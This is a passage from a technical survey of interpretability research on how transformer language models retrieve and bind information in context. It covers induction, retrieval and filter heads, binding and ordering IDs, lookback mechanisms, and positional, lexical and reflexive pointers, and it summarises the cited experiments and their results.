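Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads. Induction scores rose at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector scores rose only at around step 16,000. No head changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) weakens that idea. It trained models with a loss that excluded every token an induction circuit could predict. Copying fell substantially and the abrupt transition disappeared, but models could still learn tasks whose answers weren't in the prompt. Some copying remained, so the experiment doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from induction.

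*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers. The latter two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. But in all three, as in earlier work, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

Induction heads still matter for copying things in order. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* that removing these heads weakened models' tendency to follow a repeated item with the item that came after it earlier. It also hurt in-order recall of lists more than removing random heads did. Copying also depends on feed-forward blocks. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the top induction head of a 70-million-parameter model lowered its copying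 score by 1.41, and removing the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must answer a question about one sentence, the needle, placed in a long, unrelated text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used such tests to find the heads that fetch the answer. They count a head as copying a token when the head attends most to a token in the needle and the model is generating that same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, averaged over about 600 tests. In models from four families, only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a *retrieval head*, and roughly half or more scored zero. Models trained further, for chat or for longer texts, kept largely the same retrieval heads.

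One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend time in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. When models gave false answers without any masking, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, as heads usually do when nothing in the text matches.

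Masking retrieval heads also worsened answers to questions about recent news articles. It substantially reduced Mistral-7B's performance on reasoning problems when the model wrote out its steps, but had little effect when the model answered directly. Written reasoning evidently relies on retrieving details from the question and from earlier steps.

The retrieval score shows that a head copies from the needle, but not how the head finds the needle. Once the model has begun to recite the needle, an ordinary induction head could score well by finding the word just written in the needle and copying the word that follows. Finding the start of the answer is harder, and the average score doesn't measure it separately.

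In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same criterion at each generated token instead of averaging. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at a time, but 238 of the 1,024 were active at least once. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive tokens, only 28% were active at both. In the other four models, this overlap ranged from 32% to 51%.

They then ran each step twice, first to identify the active heads and then with those heads masked. This damaged retrieval far more than masking a similar number of the heads with the highest average scores. Other heads partly took over, but accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number masked at each step rose to 20. A fixed list therefore misses heads that matter at particular moments. The comparison favours masking the active heads at each step, though, because this targets exactly the heads that are attending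 to the right word. A head also counts as active only if it gives that word its highest attention weight, so a small shift in attention can move it in or out of the set.

Lin and colleagues also report that the model's final hidden state predicts which heads will be active at later tokens, and they interpret this as planning. A simpler explanation is that copying a needle takes several consecutive tokens, so a state that reflects copying in progress would also predict further copying.

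### When attention begins to follow content

A head can retrieve the relevant item only if its attention depends on where that item is. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) identified when a 51-million-parameter model acquired this ability. Its training data mixed simple stories with texts containing a secret codeword and, later, a question about what it was. Xu collected each head's output at the question in 2,000 such texts and calculated how many independent directions the outputs spanned. This number is near 1 for a head that copies the same thing every time and much higher for a head that copies the codeword.

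In four first-layer heads, this value rose from about 2 at training step 400 to about 22 by step 800. The model's accuracy rose from 5% at step 400 to 92% at step 1,000. Xu concludes that the heads first attended to a default position, probably the start of the text or the latest token, and later to the codeword, wherever it was. Xu measured the later attention directly at step 4,000, when the four heads put 14 to 27% of their attention on the codeword, at least 42 times as much as on a typical other position. Xu inferred the default position from the heads' outputs, but a head that spread its attention over the whole text could also produce nearly the same output each time.

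Removing the four heads at step 4,000 cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer changed nothing. These heads do something simpler than induction. They are in the first layer, where a key can reflect only a token and its position, so they can't detect whether a word followed "The secret code is". They must recognise the codewords themselves, which is possible because all the codewords came from a fixed list of 512. Models trained from other random starts relied on different sets of heads, mostly in the last layers. One that used both early and late heads was more accurate with distracting words and longer gaps, at 66% against 33%.

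*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) measured attention before and after such a change. In one head of a 160-million-parameter model, the share of attention on the second mention of a word fell from 4.7% at step 512 to 0.9% at step 2,000, then rose to 84.9% at step 3,000.

Xu also looked for induction heads in larger models and found that each model depended on three to six of them. In a 124-million-parameter model, removing the six heads that the method ranked highest cut accuracy on random A B … A sequences from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads from the same layers cut it to 10.6%. The evidence from the three models with about a billion active parameters is weaker, because they got at most 5% of these sequences right before any heads were removed.

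### Filter heads: a condition as the query

A query can also describe a kind of item. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list followed by a request such as "find the fruit". At the last token, certain middle-layer heads attended to the fruit. The researchers call these *filter heads* and propose that their queries encode the condition "is a fruit", while the keys encode each item's properties.

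To test this, researchers saved the filter heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt asking for a vehicle from a different list. In 86% of cases, the model ranked the fruit in the new list above every other item. The same 79 heads, under 2% of the total, also transferred conditions about people's professions (84%), the countries of landmarks (58%) and people's nationalities (50%), but rhyme conditions transferred in only 4% of cases. The heads seem to match on meaning that earlier layers have already added to each item.

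The condition also carried over to other list formats and languages. It still worked in 80% of cases when the original list contained no fruit, so the query can't simply have held the answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model look for either, with 65% success.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues inserted the fruit query and swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, but left their values in place. The model output the unrelated item 78% of the time. The pointer account predicts this result, although the address here is a description of the item rather than an arbitrary tag.

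Disabling the filter heads reduced accuracy at picking the matching item from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling random heads reduced it only to 99.6%. With the filter heads disabled, accuracy fell only to 89.8% at counting the matching items and to 98.6% at checking whether any existed, so the model must have other ways of doing those tasks. Transferring queries from the same number of induction heads never worked, so induction heads didn't explain the result.

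When the question came before the list, transferring the queries had almost no effect. The causal mask may explain this. If the question comes last, the items' vectors can't reflect it, so the model has to apply the condition at the end. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result as a flag in the item's vector. Programmers call these strategies lazy and eager evaluation.

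Sharma and colleagues tested for the flag by planting one. Suppose the prompt asks for the fruit and then lists an apple, a bus and a violin. In every layer, they replaced the violin's vectors with those from a run asking for an instrument, and the other items' vectors with those from runs where those items didn't match the question. They also replaced the vectors at the last two tokens, one layer at a time, with those from a run asking for the vehicle. When they made this second replacement in an early or middle layer, the model chose the violin, the only flagged item, rather than the fruit or the vehicle. When the question came after the list instead, the planted flag had little influence.

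The model can use both strategies at once. Queries saved from question-first prompts still worked 40% of the time when inserted into question-last prompts, so the filter heads had encoded the condition even where the model relied mainly on flags.

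## How language models link names to facts and fetch them by pointer

Suppose a language model reads "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and must then say what Bob eats. To fetch "pear", an attention head needs some way to get there from "Bob". The model might copy the name into the vector at "pear", so that a head can later search for "Bob" and find the food. It might give "Bob" and "pear" the same arbitrary tag and use it to get from the name to the food. Or it might store no link and go by position, taking whichever food comes a few tokens after the name.

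All three methods give the right answer on ordinary text, but their answers differ when researchers swap the tags without moving the words.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use arbitrary tags, which they call *binding IDs*. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, and short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of the two lives. On their account, the vectors at the two words of pair number k are simple sums:

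vector at the name = f(name) + b(k)

vector at the country = g(country) + c(k)

In each sum, the first term depends only on the word and the second only on the pair's number. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose ID matches Bob's.

If this is right, the vector at "Thailand" should work in other texts, as long as it stays in the second pair. Feng and Steinhardt replaced it with the vector of the second country in a different text, and the model gave that country's capital as Bob's city. They also tested whether the link depends on position. LLaMA adds position information inside each attention layer rather than to the residual stream, so researchers can change where a vector appears to be without changing its content. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people barely changed the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, because the model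 slightly favored whichever country seemed to come later, no matter which person the question was about.

The most direct test was to swap the IDs. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. The countries' own contributions cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two IDs. They then added this difference to the vector at the first country and subtracted it from the vector at the second. This swapped the IDs but left the information about each country in place. Accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. A merely confused model would have scored about 50%, so the model had linked each person to the other's country, as the pointer account predicts. Swapping the IDs at the names had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random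 vectors of the same length had no effect.

The model also used the new links in further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65B was given additional facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and had to name the color Elizabeth liked. This required going from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. Exchanging the IDs lowered its accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%.

IDs from one kind of text often worked in another. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the researchers erased the differences between the IDs in the capitals task and inserted differences from other tasks:

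| Source of the inserted IDs | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| Capitals task itself | 88% |
| All the people listed first, then all the countries | 87% |
| People and the fruit they like | 80% |
| Colors and shapes | 71% |
| People and their biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

The experiments worked better in larger models, and Feng and Steinhardt report binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested.

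Feng and Steinhardt also found a task that a model solved without binding IDs. Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, read two answer options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then had to classify a film review by letter. The model stored the letter itself beside the option, which they call *direct binding*. If it had used binding IDs, the vector at "Negative" would have held only the word's meaning and the number of the pair, so replacing it with the vector from a text with "A: Negative" in the same place would have changed nothing. Instead, replacing only the vectors at the end of each option word and the whitespace after it made the model swap the letters in almost every case.

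### Ordering IDs

In the capitals task, the number of a pair is also its place in the text, so the tag might only encode "first" or "second". In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for such a code, which they call an *ordering ID*. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with "Box Z contains the". They collected the vector at the box's letter in that last phrase from 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction tracked the box's place in the list.

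To test whether the model used this direction, they moved the vector for the first box along it in equal steps. After one step, the model gave the stone as the contents of Box Z, and after two or three steps, the map. After four, it skipped the next item and gave the one after it. The code therefore behaves like a scale on which each place in the list covers a range of values, rather than a set of separate symbols. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs were similar in that mixtures of valid IDs also worked as IDs, provided the two in use were far enough apart.

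Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction tracks an item's order in the list or its token position. They put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which moved every item without changing the order. The value along the direction was strongly related to order and almost unrelated to filler length. This rules out distance in tokens from the start of the text, but the direction could still track distance back from the question.

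Dai and colleagues also tested sentences that don't place any item in a box, such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The ordering IDs of the first item and the first box still matched almost as closely as before. So an ordering ID records when something was mentioned, whether or not the text links it to anything. If models use these IDs to link a name to a fact, something else must determine which items belong together. They didn't study how the IDs arise in the list or which heads compare them.

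The same group's follow-up, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), found a subspace for relations between entities that kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled the text. Changing activations in this subspace still steered the output after shuffling. The subspace could help monitor a model's internal state, for example by showing that the model has linked a CEO to "female", as the text implies, rather than following the stereotype.

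### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models use ordering IDs from the first mention of a name to the final answer. They describe a recurring pattern called a *lookback*, which has four parts:

1. An early token holds a *reference*, such as the ordering ID "first character".
2. Attention copies the reference to a later token, where it serves as an *address*. The same token also holds a *payload*, the information that the model may need later.
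3. Attention also copies the reference to a token still further on, where it serves as a *pointer*.
4. At that last token, a head turns the pointer into its query. The address produces a matching key, and the head's OV circuit brings the payload forward.

The pointer and the address needn't be identical vectors, as long as the query and the key made from them match.

An induction head also matches a query with a copied tag, but it needs only one copy. In the "Mrs Dursley" example, the second "Mrs" itself supplies the query. In a lookback, the model copies the reference twice, so the pointer can be at a token unrelated to the reference, such as the colon after "Answer". The payload can also be a pointer to something else, so one lookback can supply the pointer for the next.

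Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might favor this arrangement. A model processes a story before it receives any questions about it. If it stores addresses beside facts that may matter later, it can work out which fact to fetch once the question arrives. The filter heads described in the previous section divide the work in a similar way when the question comes after the list.

### Tracing a lookback in Llama-3-70B

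The stories in the experiment all followed the same pattern as this one: Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, and Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer before Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. A question then asked what one of them believed a container held, and the model had to answer "unknown" if that person hadn't seen it filled. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered about 95% of these questions correctly. For each intervention, Prakash and colleagues used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

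Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. On this account, the model gives Carla, the cup and coffee ordering IDs that mark them as the second character, second object and second drink. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the "coffee" token, where together they form an address. The payload at that address is the drink's ordering ID. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the final colon as a pointer. The first lookback, the *binding lookback*, matches this pointer with the address and returns "second drink". The *answer lookback* then uses that result as its pointer to find the token marked as the second drink, and returns "coffee".

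| Layers | Tokens | What the residual stream holds there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and objects in the story | their ordering IDs, the references |
| 33–38 | drinks in the story | the address (IDs of the character and object) and its payload (ID of the drink) |
| 34–52 | final colon | the ID of the right drink, as a pointer |
| from 56 | final colon | the drink itself |

The model fetches the answer between layers 52 and 56. The evidence for this last step comes from an interchange intervention at the colon. In the original story, Bob pours beer first and Carla pours coffee second, so the right answer to the question about Carla's cup is "coffee". The source story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks. Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer to the same question is "tea".

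When the researchers copied the colon's vector from the source run into the original run after layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases. By then, the vector contained the drink. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong for both runs.

Only a vector that means something like "the first drink" leads to the answer "beer". If the colon had already held the drink, the model would have answered "tea". If it had held the names from the question, the model would have looked up Carla's cup in the original story and answered "coffee". The intervention is less artificial than many others, because a question about Bob's bottle should put much the same pointer at the colon of the original story.

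Prakash and colleagues tested the addresses by copying vectors between identical words. They reversed the two sentences of a story, so that "beer" came second, and copied its vector into the run where "beer" came first. They did the same for "coffee" and did not change the question. When they copied the vectors at layers 33 to 38, the model answered with the other drink. If it had stored each drink with its owner's name, its answer would have stayed the same, because each vector was copied to the same word it came from.

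In a third experiment, the researchers tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same reference. They replaced the vectors at the characters and objects with ones from a story that mentioned them in the opposite order. When they held the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink. When they let the vectors at the drinks change as well, the answer mostly stayed the same. The account predicts this, because an address and a pointer that change together still match.

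In the main experiments on Llama-3-70B, the researchers got similar results when they replaced only a small subspace of each vector instead of the whole vector. They found that the ordering IDs pass through the names in the question before reaching the colon. Prakash and colleagues note on their project page that an earlier study of how models track entities found a step like the answer lookback.

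The experiments gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and for Qwen2.5-14B this included stories with three characters. Most smaller models did poorly on the task, so the results give little evidence about how those models link names to facts. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs, patching Llama-3-70B produced the pointer's effect at layers 33 to 51 and the answer's effect after layer 59. But the pointers occupied different subspaces in the two sets of stories. The model seems to follow the same steps in both sets but use different pointer formats.

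A similar sequence occurs in models that answer questions about images. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B three colored squares and asked for the color of one by its position relative to another. They replaced the last token's vector with the one from a run with different colors and a different target. Before layer 20 this had no effect. At layers 20 to 22, the model gave the color in the original image at the place of the other run's target, and from layer 23 it gave the color from the other image. However, most of the information about order came from the vision encoder, the network that converts the image into vectors for the language model. This information was spread over the background as well as the squares, whereas in text the ordering IDs are at the words they describe.

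### A stated condition changes what the model fetches

Some of the stories ended with two more sentences: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." These sentences change the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this condition with a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom a reference, the *visibility ID*. One copy of the ID stays in the sentence as an address, and another goes to the tokens that follow, including the question, as a pointer. When the two match, the model fetches information about the person Bob can see.

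To test this, they took a story in which the character in the question couldn't see the other and copied in vectors from a story in which that character could. The replacement counted as working if the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the vectors of the visibility sentences worked at layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Neither replacement worked alone in the layers between. Replacing both sets of vectors together worked at every layer from 10 onwards.

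Prakash and colleagues suggest that the gap appears because replacing one set of vectors at layers 24 to 31 changes only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer match. That explanation is plausible, but the gap would also appear if the model copied the information directly, a part at a time, over the same layers. Replacing the sentence's vectors would then be too late for the parts already copied, and replacing the question's vectors would be too early for the parts not yet copied. The experiment has no equivalent of the answer "beer", which only a pointer would produce, so the evidence for this lookback is weaker than for the answer lookback.

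Prakash and colleagues conjecture that the payload of the visibility lookback is the ordering ID of the observed character, which the model could use to find what that character did. As evidence, they blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, and the intervention became less effective. The model must therefore bring some information from the earlier text into that sentence, but the experiment doesn't identify what it is. Stories with two characters can't identify it either, because "the observed character" and "the other character" are always the same person. Stories with three characters might, but none of the three models solved those consistently when they included visibility sentences.

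Whatever the payload is, a condition stated in the text determines which information reaches the answer. This is conditional computation only in a loose sense, because the experiments show that the condition changes what the model fetches, not that the model switches between two operations.

### Questions coded by the order of the facts

In the restaurant stories, the second character always fills the second object with the second drink. An ordering ID could therefore mark the position of a character, a drink or a whole fact. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes some of these possibilities by studying the vector at the last token of the prompt, after the model has read the facts and the question.

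Zhou's hypothesis is that at some intermediate layer this vector is a sum:

h(C, q) = c(C) + a(p) + ε

C is the text containing the facts, q is the question, and p is the queried fact's position among the facts. The *context offset* c(C) depends only on the text, and the *fact address* a(p) depends only on the position, whatever names and foods the text contains. The remainder, ε, should be small.

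The equation makes a prediction that is easy to check. If the question changes from the first fact to the second while the text stays the same, the offset cancels out:

h(C, q₂) − h(C, q₁) ≈ a(2) − a(1)

Zhou calls the average of this difference over many texts the *ordinal vector*. It should point the same way for new names, and the opposite way if the two facts swap places while the questions name the same people in the same order. If the model coded questions by name instead, swapping the facts would make no difference. Zhou measured agreement by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. For new names it averaged 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. After the facts swapped places it was −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85 respectively.

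In lists of four facts, however, the fact addresses explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 49% in Llama and only 29% in Gemma. Part of the unexplained variation in Gemma probably reflects the answer, because the vector at the layer used for that model already contains a good deal of information about the requested food. The name in the question explained little additional variation in any model at these layers.

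Zhou gave one of the four facts in a list two subjects, so that a name's place in the list could differ from its fact's place. One list begins "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In questions where these places differed, the vector was closer to the address for the fact's place than to the address for the name's place in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama. This also fits the lookback account, because by this stage the last token should hold the ordering ID of the food rather than of the person, and the pear is the second food. Since every fact in the test has exactly one food, the result doesn't show whether the model counts facts or foods.

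Zhou then used the ordinal vectors to change the model's answers. Suppose a new list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and the question is about Petra. Adding the vector that leads from the first fact to the second should make the model answer "amaranth", even though the vector comes from texts that never mention Freya or amaranth. To estimate an upper bound, Zhou replaced the last token's vector with the one the model produces for the same list when the question is about Freya. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer.

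| Test | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector, new lists of four facts | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Ceiling for these lists | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Ordinal vector, facts in short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
| Ceiling for the paragraphs | 92.8% | 96.3% | 83.1% |
| Two-subject lists, vector chosen by order of facts | 65.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| Two-subject lists, vector chosen by order of names | 0% | 0% | 0% |

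Random vectors of the same length almost never produced the predicted answer. On the new lists, the ordinal vector reached 87% of the ceiling in Qwen, 56% in Gemma and 39% in Llama. The ceiling shows that changing this one vector is usually enough to redirect the answer, so when the ordinal vector fails, the addresses in the new list must differ somewhat from the average.

Another test supports this explanation. Zhou replaced the whole vector at the last token with one from a different text, where the question was about a fact in a different position. The model then answered with the food at that position in its own text in 80.9% of cases in Qwen, 72.0% in Gemma and 51.3% in Llama. On the same prompts, the ordinal vectors produced this answer in only 55.5%, 44.3% and 25.8% of cases. A complete vector therefore transfers the address between texts more reliably than an average difference does.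 As with "beer" in the restaurant story, the answer combines the position from one text with the food from another.

Zhou also ruled out the possibility, left open by Dai and colleagues, that models find a fact by its distance in tokens from the question. With filler between the facts, order and distance sometimes predicted different answers. In those cases, the models chose the answer predicted by order more often than the one predicted by distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

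The vectors also carried over between relations. When tested on who owns which animal or who visited which city, a vector calibrated on who eats what, once adjusted for length, worked nearly as well as vectors calibrated on those relations. Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, had found that pointers in their two sets of stories occupied different subspaces. The results may differ because Zhou's lists were much more alike than the two sets of stories.

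A question about a sentence such as "Alice loves Bob" can ask for the person who loves or the person who is loved. For these questions, the last token's vector reflected both the fact's position and the role being asked about. Together, these two coordinates explained 82% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 65% in Gemma and 70% in Llama.

In Gemma, as in Llama-3-70B, the answer replaces the address in later layers. The ordinal vector worked in 44.3% of cases at layer 22 and in none at layer 23. Replacing the whole vector in late layers often transferred the first word of the other text's answer. In one case, the other text's answer was "baked trout" and the food at the corresponding place in the model's own text was "pear tart". The model answered "baked apple crumble", taking "baked" from the other text and continuing with "apple crumble", the right answer to its original question.

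Checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, show that the code for order began to form before the model could use it to answer questions. After 5 billion tokens of training, changing the order of the facts left the difference vector between two questions almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.98, as if the vector reflected only the names. The model also gave almost no right answers at that stage, so it had no working method of lookup by name. After 17 billion tokens, it named the right food about as often as guessing among the four would, but fact addresses already explained up to 29% of the variation between questions. By 42 billion tokens, the cosine had fallen to −0.61 and the model answered half of the questions correctly.

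The method works less well on longer lists. With eight facts, the ordinal vectors produced the predicted answer in 33.7% of cases in Qwen, 21.1% in Gemma and 7.2% in Llama. They worked best for the first fact and worse towards the middle of the list, where neighboring addresses are closer together and easier for the model to confuse. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a text, where models draw on other cues, including the words themselves.

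## How accurate the pointer account is

Most of the evidence that language models fetch linked items by order comes from short lists, where even an imprecise pointer works. With two facts, for example, a pointer that means only "not the first" is enough to find the second. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger used lists of up to 20 groups of linked words and found that position alone predicts the models' answers poorly, and that the models combine position with two other kinds of pointer.

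### Three pointers that disagree

The experiment is an interchange intervention on two texts chosen so that each kind of pointer leads to a different answer:

| | Base text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
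| Right answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the last token's residual vector from the source run into the base run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model's next output depends on what that vector contains.

- Under the *positional mechanism*, it contains the place of the pair in question. Ann comes second in the source, so the model should give the second item in the base, "jam".
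- Under the *lexical mechanism*, it contains the name from the question. Ann loves ale in the base, so the model should answer "ale".
- Under the *reflexive mechanism*, it contains a pointer to the answer word itself, which the model uses to find that word in the text. The source answer was "pie", which also occurs in the base, so the model should answer "pie".

If the swap has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

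The reflexive mechanism solves a problem that the causal mask creates. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" The vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later in the text, so a search for "tea" would not find "Tim". The vector at "tea", however, can store a pointer back to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, it picks up this pointer and passes it to the last token. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma-2-2B from the question word to its earlier occurrence and the next token, accuracy on questions of this type fell to 6%. The lexical pointer needs only the word in the question. For questions that the lexical mechanism can handle, accuracy stayed at 90% when they blocked attention from the question word to every listed item.

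The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied vector might already contain the answer rather than a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed the source answer to "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the base. The model did not output "cod" when they copied the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So the earlier vector held a pointer, and the base contained no matching word for it to retrieve. The later result also shows that the model can output a word that is absent from the text.

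### How much position explains

The study tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians and their instruments, and two of the models on ten tasks in all.

In lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it determined only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle of the list. There, mostly the reflexive pointer took over if the requested word came first in its group, the lexical pointer if it came last, and both if it came between two others. Many answers matched none of the three pointers' predictions, but these clustered around the group that the positional pointer indicated. The 20% counts only exact matches, so it understates the influence of position.

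The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. When the researchers padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to the length of a 20-group list, the results barely changed. The number of groups may matter because later fact addresses crowd together, as described in the previous section. Suppose the last token's vector is an address plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the nearest other address is a distance d away. The model fetches the wrong fact if the noise towards that neighbor exceeds d/2, so the chance of an error depends on d/(2σ). In Zhou's lists of up to eight facts, the distance to the nearest neighbor explained 82% of the within-model variation in how reliably an added vector reached a fact.

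The 20% is how often the model follows the positional pointer when an intervention makes the pointers conflict. It doesn't measure how much position contributes in an ordinary run, where all three pointers lead to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues set the positional pointer to lead to the same item as one of the others, the model consistently gave that item.

To predict the outcome of the conflicts, they combined the three mechanisms in one formula, following an approach that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, had developed. The score of the item in group i is

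Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead. The first term is a bell curve centered on i_P, so neighboring groups also get some of the score. Its width varies with the place in the list:

σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups. The other two terms add a fixed amount to exactly one group each. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a list of 20, the formula has 44 numbers to fit: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and three numbers for the width.

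The researchers compared the formula's predictions with Gemma-2-2B's actual probabilities on held-out combinations of the three pointers. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no overlap. Each range below covers questions about the first, second and third word of a group.

| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.94–0.96 |
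| All three, but with position exact instead of spread out | 0.85–0.86 |
| Spread-out position alone | 0.69–0.84 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67–0.68 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44–0.57 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42–0.46 |

On average, the full formula scores 0.95, a uniform guess 0.5, and exact position alone 0.44. Exact position does worse than guessing because it puts all the probability on one group and gets no credit for a near miss. This is strong evidence against a precise positional pointer but much weaker evidence against any role for position, since a spread-out positional term does fairly well by itself, scoring 0.77 to 0.87 across two tasks in Qwen2.5-7B.

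The 0.95 was measured against target distributions that were each averaged over 150 interventions, so it reflects how well the formula predicts the frequency of each answer, not what the model will say about a particular text. The formula also omits an interaction found in the same experiments. The lexical pointer has more effect when its target is near the positional pointer's target, and less when it is near the reflexive pointer's target.

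A different method gives some independent support for two of the three mechanisms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) analyzed which features attention heads match between queries and keys, and found separate subspaces for the order of a group and for the identity of the word in the question. Queries and keys were aligned in both subspaces.

### Poor recall from the middle of long texts

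Language models often use information less well when it is in the middle of a long input, an effect called "lost in the middle". Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the mixture of pointers might explain it. They put up to 500 tokens of neutral text between the groups, which lengthened the input to about 10,000 tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, lexical pointers lost influence as the filler grew. Positional pointers gained a little influence but became less precise, and they carried almost no information for the first half of the list, except for the very first group. These changes would leave the model without a precise pointer for much of the text.

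This evidence comes from one small model on one task, and there are other explanations. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), Hsieh and colleagues found that attention is biased toward the beginning and end of a text regardless of content, and that correcting for this bias improved models' use of the middle. The pattern is also less uniform than the name "lost in the middle" suggests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models are biased toward the beginning and others toward the end, and that the bias changes with the task and text length.

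In large models, there may be little position bias left to explain, at least for inputs of moderate length. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and moved the one containing the answer between five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions, a gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions, which could easily be chance. Gaps were larger in some other languages, such as 6.2 points in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4.

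### Sorting inputs by whether the hypothesis holds

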